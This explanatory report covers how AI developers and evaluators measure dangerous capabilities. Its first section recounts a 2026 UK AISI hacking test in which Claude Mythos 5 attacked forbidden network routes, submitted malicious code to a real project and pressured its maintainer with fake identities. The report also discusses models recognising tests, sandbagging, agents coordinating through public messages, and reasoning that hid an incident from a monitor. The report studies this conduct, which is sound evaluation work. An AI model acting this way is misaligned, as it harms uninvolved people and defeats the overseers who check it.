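Evaluators look for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, mainly by reading the chain of thought. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. An experiment from the same period gives this method some support. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

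That evidence is most reassuring for long tasks, where a model would have to plan its underperformance and keep its errors plausible. Deliberately choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes much less planning and may leave no trace. For such tests, evaluators have more reason to train the model further in the skill and see whether it suddenly does much better.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

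In July 2026, a UK AISI test of hacking ability unexpectedly produced evidence about the models' conduct. AISI asked seven models to retrieve protected data from simulated networks, over 122 runs. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

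In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The 9 runs out of 43 do not give a reliable rate. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. A model that obeyed the instructions would have failed however skilled it was, so its score would have understated its ability. The runs were also not independent. UK AISI found that one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

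To find out what had driven the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while another AI model generated realistic responses to its commands. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

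With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced that to 3 of 25. With so few replays, the true rate after that instruction could be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is much too large to be chance.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, a warning in the model's notes before the attack began was very effective, but evidence that arrived later made little difference. The table's first two rows come from AISI's replays and the rest from Anthropic's.

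| When | What the model's notes or surroundings contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About to submit the code | 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| About to submit the code | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| Before the attack | No added warning | Began the attack in 83% |
| Before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
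| During the attack | No added evidence | Stopped by its own choice in 2% |
| During the attack | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Together, the two sets of replays suggest that information about harm mattered mainly before Mythos 5 committed to the plan. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and says the model's own progress notes convinced it that its approach was sound. Järviniemi and colleagues instead describe "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. Both explanations could be true, and the replays do not show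 how much each contributed.

An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have got correct answers but misjudged what the model would do. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

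Newer Claude models began the attack far less often than Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports rates of 0–13% in Anthropic's replays for three other models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

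Reading the chain of thought does not settle this disagreement. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct. When researchers asked afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, but models may also recognise more tests than they mention. The newer Claude models showed much higher awareness of being tested, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would act in real use.

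### What an evaluator needs besides the score

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. This table gives the results of AISI's 100 simulated hacking scenarios, in which attacking an outsider was always against the rules. The last column shows the main reason found in each model's chain of thought when it did not complete the attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
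|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

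GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. It might well go further where attacking was easier. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, zero attempts would put the upper bound on its attempt rate at about 1%. But the researchers used each scenario three times, so the runs may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, which would raise the bound to about 3%. Neither bound applies to situations in which the model does not suspect a test.

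The two zeros would look the same without the reasoning transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues say that chain-of-thought analysis was crucial to understanding the July incident, though they had no clear way to verify what the models wrote. Reasoning that justifies an attack can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its monitor for reviewing past activity would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

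An evaluator also needs to know how the model was trained. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they lacked the information to check. Training also affects how far an evaluator can trust the transcripts. If a developer has penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may only have learned to leave them out, and an outsider cannot tell this from a clean transcript.

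METR introduced a way to get such facts in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, when it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR says the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Lucas Sato confirmed on the forum LessWrong that METR had withheld the checklist's specific wording and some other details from the published report, and said that none of the omissions affected its conclusions. Without the wording, readers cannot judge whether METR asked the right questions.

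METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released after GPT-5, could complete half of the software tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, but the plausible range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Despite this uncertainty, METR judged the model to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because there had been no changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting that would significantly affect the risk. METR could not have established the absence of such changes from test scores alone.

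By June 2026, METR was getting considerably more information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers companies' internal use of AI. For the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review.

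A developer's answers are self-reported, and METR cannot confirm most facts about training by testing the finished model. But specific answers are more useful than a general assurance of safety, because an employee, an auditor or a later document can show that one of them is false. The answers apply only to the model and training they describe, so a later training run can make them out of date.

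## Evidence that a capability would raise real-world risk

A model could answer every question on a biology test correctly and still add little to the risk of an attack, because the people likely to attempt one might already know the answers or might fail at some other step. Companies therefore define many thresholds by *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources available to them.

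Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) defines two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

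### From a capability to a risk

Judging either threshold requires knowing who would use the model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons. When it released the stronger Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An experiment with undergraduates would help test the first judgement but would hardly help test the second.

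The judge also needs to know what the same people would achieve without the model. If 6% of novices would succeed using the internet and 12% using a model, the model doubles their chances. An increase from 0.01% to 0.02% is also a doubling, but it would produce only one extra success in 10,000 attempts. The phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify whether the ratio or the difference matters.

Then there is the *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. Suppose that a project has three steps and that a novice who reaches each one completes it with a probability of 80%, 50% and 2% respectively. The chance of finishing is:

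0.80 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.8%

A model that makes the first step certain to succeed raises the overall chance of success only from 0.8% to 1%. A model that raises the third step's chance of success from 2% to 10% raises the overall chance to 4%. A developer that tested only the first step could see a perfect score and badly overestimate or underestimate the risk. To choose the right test, the developer needs to know which step is the bottleneck.

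If a trigger depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, whoever judges it also has to know whether those safeguards would stop the person in question.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally screen their questions. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

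Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

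The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

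The main result is null, but it is only weak evidence that the models had no effect. Its interval is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

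n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constants are for a test that looks only for improvement, with a 5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The planned rates give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 the researchers chose. But if only 6.6% succeed without the models, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 350 people per group. The researchers calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

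The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI models grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

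The cell-growing result is weaker than its P value of 0.025 makes it look. The test counted only improvements, and one that also allowed for harm would give a P value of about 0.05. The researchers did not adjust for comparing several tasks, and the result is significant only among people who kept attending. The consistency across the 21 steps is more persuasive, although steps within a task are not independent, because a person who never starts a task fails every step in it.

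The trial also showed that bottlenecks are hard to identify in advance. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn the technique from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than the experts and a pilot study had suggested. Participants who used AI models ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

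The effect was far larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without access did about equally well. A developer with only these results could easily overestimate how much AI would help a novice in the lab.

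### What an older trial says about newer models

For most of the trial, participants used models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. They had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart. An eight-week trial that started the day Mythos 5.1 came out would have left about two weeks for analysis before Mythos 5.2 replaced it.

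If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices to finish, newer models would very probably help at least as much. A null result does not rule out that a more capable model would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using theirs as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

Some of the findings should last longer than others. The internet group's results remain a useful baseline because they did not depend on any AI model. Difficulties with handling cells or judging their health by eye may persist until models can demonstrate techniques as well as describe them. But wrong DNA sequences are a weakness of the model, and the researchers cite a newer biology system that makes far fewer such errors. If those errors held participants back at the DNA step, the same novices in the same laboratory could get a different result with a current model.

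### How Anthropic has judged its models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out the uplift described in its policy at the time. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model describes trials that measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Experts also probed the model for dangerous help, and Anthropic tested its knowledge of virology and its ability to evade DNA order screening.

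More than a year later, in the July 2026 Opus 5 system card, Anthropic still found it difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. It treated Opus 5 as having passed because the model was broadly more capable than others it had already treated that way. Anthropic reasons that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards for that level are in place. That is sensible for deciding on a release, but it leaves nobody with a good measurement of how much the model would help an attacker if the safeguards failed.

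Anthropic continued this approach with Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 2026). It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as its Fable models, the publicly available versions of Mythos.

Anthropic has had to defend its judgement that CB-2 has not been met. Its confidence in that judgement fell in June 2026 with Mythos 5, and in September the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) still described the judgement as held "with some uncertainty".

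| Model | Released in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but much less clear than for earlier models |
| Opus 5 | July | Not crossed; weaker than Mythos 5 overall, though level or slightly ahead on automated tests |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Not crossed; modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and with several of the same disqualifying weaknesses |
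| Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed; better than its predecessors, but still with failures of judgement |

Several of these judgements depend on a comparison with an earlier model. This works well when the new model is weaker, as with Opus 5, but less well when each model is a little stronger than the last, because five successive gains of 15% amount to a doubling. Anthropic also changed the threshold during this period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons in its contents, so the earlier and later judgements may address slightly different questions. The public version of that report is redacted.

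In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR found that most of the case depended on exercises with people, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May, three months before Mythos 5.1.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the main findings. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. But no report had ever scored above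 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Compressing 15 days of work into two is a large speed gain that would matter a great deal to a team that already had an expert to discard the bad ideas. CB-2 concerns a team without that expert, so the low feasibility scores are more relevant. They support Anthropic's conclusion, provided the model performed as well as it could. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

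Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. He objects that Anthropic gathers data, sees a modest improvement and then decides, without having said what result would have changed its mind. He expects some model to eventually bring a step change, perhaps because someone finds a way around the current weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

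The weaknesses that kept these models below CB-2 may not disappear gradually. A team might add a second model to check whether the first one's ideas are new, and feasibility could then jump without any new release. Anthropic would see this in advance only if its own testers had tried the same setup.

### Whether the safeguards hold

The novices in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, but most people who use a leading model cannot turn them off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, the weaker Opus 5 answers instead.

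A developer's figures on blocked requests are easy to misread, because a drop can reflect fewer false alarms rather than weaker safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust.

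A new classifier that blocks far fewer requests may still stop the dangerous ones. Suppose the old classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. If the new one blocks 85% fewer, the remaining 150 blocks could include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them. An outsider therefore needs to know what share of dangerous requests the new classifier stops, including those from people deliberately trying to evade it. The protection it provides also depends on the actor. A novice may give up after a refusal, whereas a well-resourced team could try to steal the model or obtain vetted access under a false pretext.

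### Why hacking is easier to measure

An evaluator can let a model attack a copy of real software without hurting anyone. If the attack works, experts don't need to estimate whether it is feasible. For example, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval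 of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they had results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model. The maintainers of curl, a code library already heavily audited and scanned with other AI tools, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain was probably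 fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Cybersecurity has the same baseline problem as biology, but researchers can solve it by giving an old and a new model the same code and budget. Anthropic has since published a test that is closer to this. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The share missed fell from 18.7% to 10.4%, a larger proportional change than the rise in the share found. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, either model may have been trained on descriptions of some of them.

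An exact measurement of a model's hacking skill would not be enough to determine how much it raises risk, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Whether attackers gain more than defenders depends on who gets access to the model and how quickly software makers release and install fixes.

### Evidence that developers cannot get

Intelligence agencies may know which groups want biological weapons, what skills they have and where earlier attempts went wrong. A threat model depends on these facts, but governments classify most of them. A developer may get advice from someone with a security clearance, but that person cannot fully explain it, and the developer cannot publish the reasons.

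Attackers' intentions are even harder to learn, because people planning an attack hide it and very few have tried. Yet the risk from a given uplift depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, then on average ten attempts would produce 0.01 extra successful attacks and a thousand attempts would produce one.

Having volunteers build a real weapon would be too dangerous, so researchers test harmless substitutes and isolated steps. Hong and colleagues deliberately used unrelated materials for the different tasks and left out obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory. An attacker would have to do both and then connect all the steps. Tests of large-scale manipulation also differ from real conditions. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher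 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

Once people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer has no record of their questions and cannot stop them from removing its safeguards. Another developer may argue that its new model adds little to the danger from models already available. To apply this marginal-risk argument properly, it would have to measure the uplift from the best downloadable model with its safeguards removed, and repeat the work whenever a better one appeared.

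### How far to rely on experts

Because so much information is missing, the decision usually depends on expert judgement. Experts can assess a dangerous plan without carrying it out, and they can finish in days, while a laboratory trial takes months. They also notice faults that a score would not show, such as Mythos 5.2's tendency to present minor variations on existing work as new.

The forecasts for the laboratory trial are a reason to be cautious about relying on expert predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They overestimated both the novices and the models, though they could underestimate the next generation of models.

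People are also poor judges of how much a model has helped them. During the trial, participants without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped, while those who had them became less convinced. This weakens the finding that most participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise thought their task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise also had no comparison group that worked for the same 16 hours without it.

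Anthropic could make its experts' judgements easier to check without waiting for another laboratory trial. It could include a comparison group in each exercise, have graders score the reports without knowing which model produced them, and ask the experts to predict the scores beforehand. Before it tests the next model, it could also publish the feasibility score at which it would no longer rule out CB-2, which would answer Mowshowitz's objection.

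## AI research automation and internal models

Some triggers depend on a developer's internal information because they concern AI speeding up AI research, or risks from *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model within the company. Independent researchers can measure how much a public model helps novices in a laboratory, but not how much an unreleased model helps the staff of the company that built it. For that, they would need internal test scores, experimental results and computing budgets, which developers guard closely because rivals could copy what works.

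The main worry about faster research is that if a model takes over much of the coding and experimentation, its successor will arrive sooner and can take over more. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) adds that each round leaves less time to check the new model before it helps build the next. By the time Anthropic crosses its threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

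### What the thresholds require

The table paraphrases Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

| Company | Level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Overall progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend would lead to further acceleration; or models could replace all research staff at competitive cost |
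| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist; or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
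| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at about the same total cost |

The same facts can therefore lead to different conclusions. A company progressing at 1.9 times its old pace would be just below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling and far below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. The pace of progress isn't part of OpenAI's definition of its High level. When OpenAI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level, outsiders learned that the company considered the model a very useful assistant, but not whether the company's research was moving twice as fast.

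### Staff surveys and code counts

The easiest way to find out how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

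Suppose staff spend half of a research project waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up. If they do everything else 12 times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of its original time, so it finishes only 1.85 times as fast.

Respondents may also disagree about what "productive" means. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that this could mean Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI assistance or losing all of it and having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. Framing the survey question as this kind of choice would at least make staff's answers comparable.

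Anthropic has relied on surveys in its decisions. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence: internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

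Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, and that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. The 80% share doesn't show whether Claude devised the programs or typed out ones that engineers had already planned in detail.

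Still, an eightfold increase is probably informative. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa, who calculates that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers from coding agents alone. Estimating the company's rate of progress from that gain would also require knowing how much of the research depends on code and how much on experiments.

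### Controlled studies and research budgets

An experiment can test whether people are right about their own speed. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on software tasks and timed the developers. In early 2025, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). When METR (2026) tried again, it thought developers had probably become faster with AI, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

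These participants were also not staff at a leading AI company using its newest internal model. Such a company could run the same experiment on its own researchers, and the result would be much more relevant to the threshold. But every task done without AI would delay research the company wants to finish before its competitors do.

Another possible measure is how much computing a company gives to research run by AI agents. This shows how heavily the company relies on agents, but they can use a great deal of computing and discover nothing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposal for connecting spending to results. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

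METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction would take about 16 hours of human work, costing $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, but GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's rate, people would have produced Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

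The human cost is very uncertain, and the models started from an entry that volunteers had already optimised heavily, so few easy gains remained. Stronger models have since appeared. An outsider could repeat the test with any public model, but applying it to Anthropic's or OpenAI's own research would require the company's spending records and a way to price each discovery.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

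The measure closest to Anthropic's threshold is how fast its models' capabilities improve. The company combines many benchmark scores into one index, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An evaluator plots each model's score against its date and compares the slope before and after some point. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined the company's data on unreleased models, training compute, algorithms, staffing and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main result is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

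The figure depends a good deal on which models and methods go into it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports several alternatives, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz) gives Anthropic's earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
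| METR, adding newer internal models | 1.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos had brought a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included. An outsider could therefore have analysed every public benchmark score correctly and still missed the acceleration.

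The index also has limits that more data would not remove. It covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Benchmarks also saturate. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic lowered its confidence in its research assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

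### Whether AI caused the acceleration

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. By then, developers had begun using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power before answering. One index, from a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

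METR tried to rule out causes other than AI for the acceleration at Anthropic. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. According to 80,000 Hours, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

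On the simplest reading, a pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, of which AI supplied 80%, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.18 times as fast as before. The estimate depends on the quality of the list of alternatives that METR considered, and readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

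Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that withholding details of what is speeding up the company's AI development makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing those details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risk. That is a serious reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

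### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

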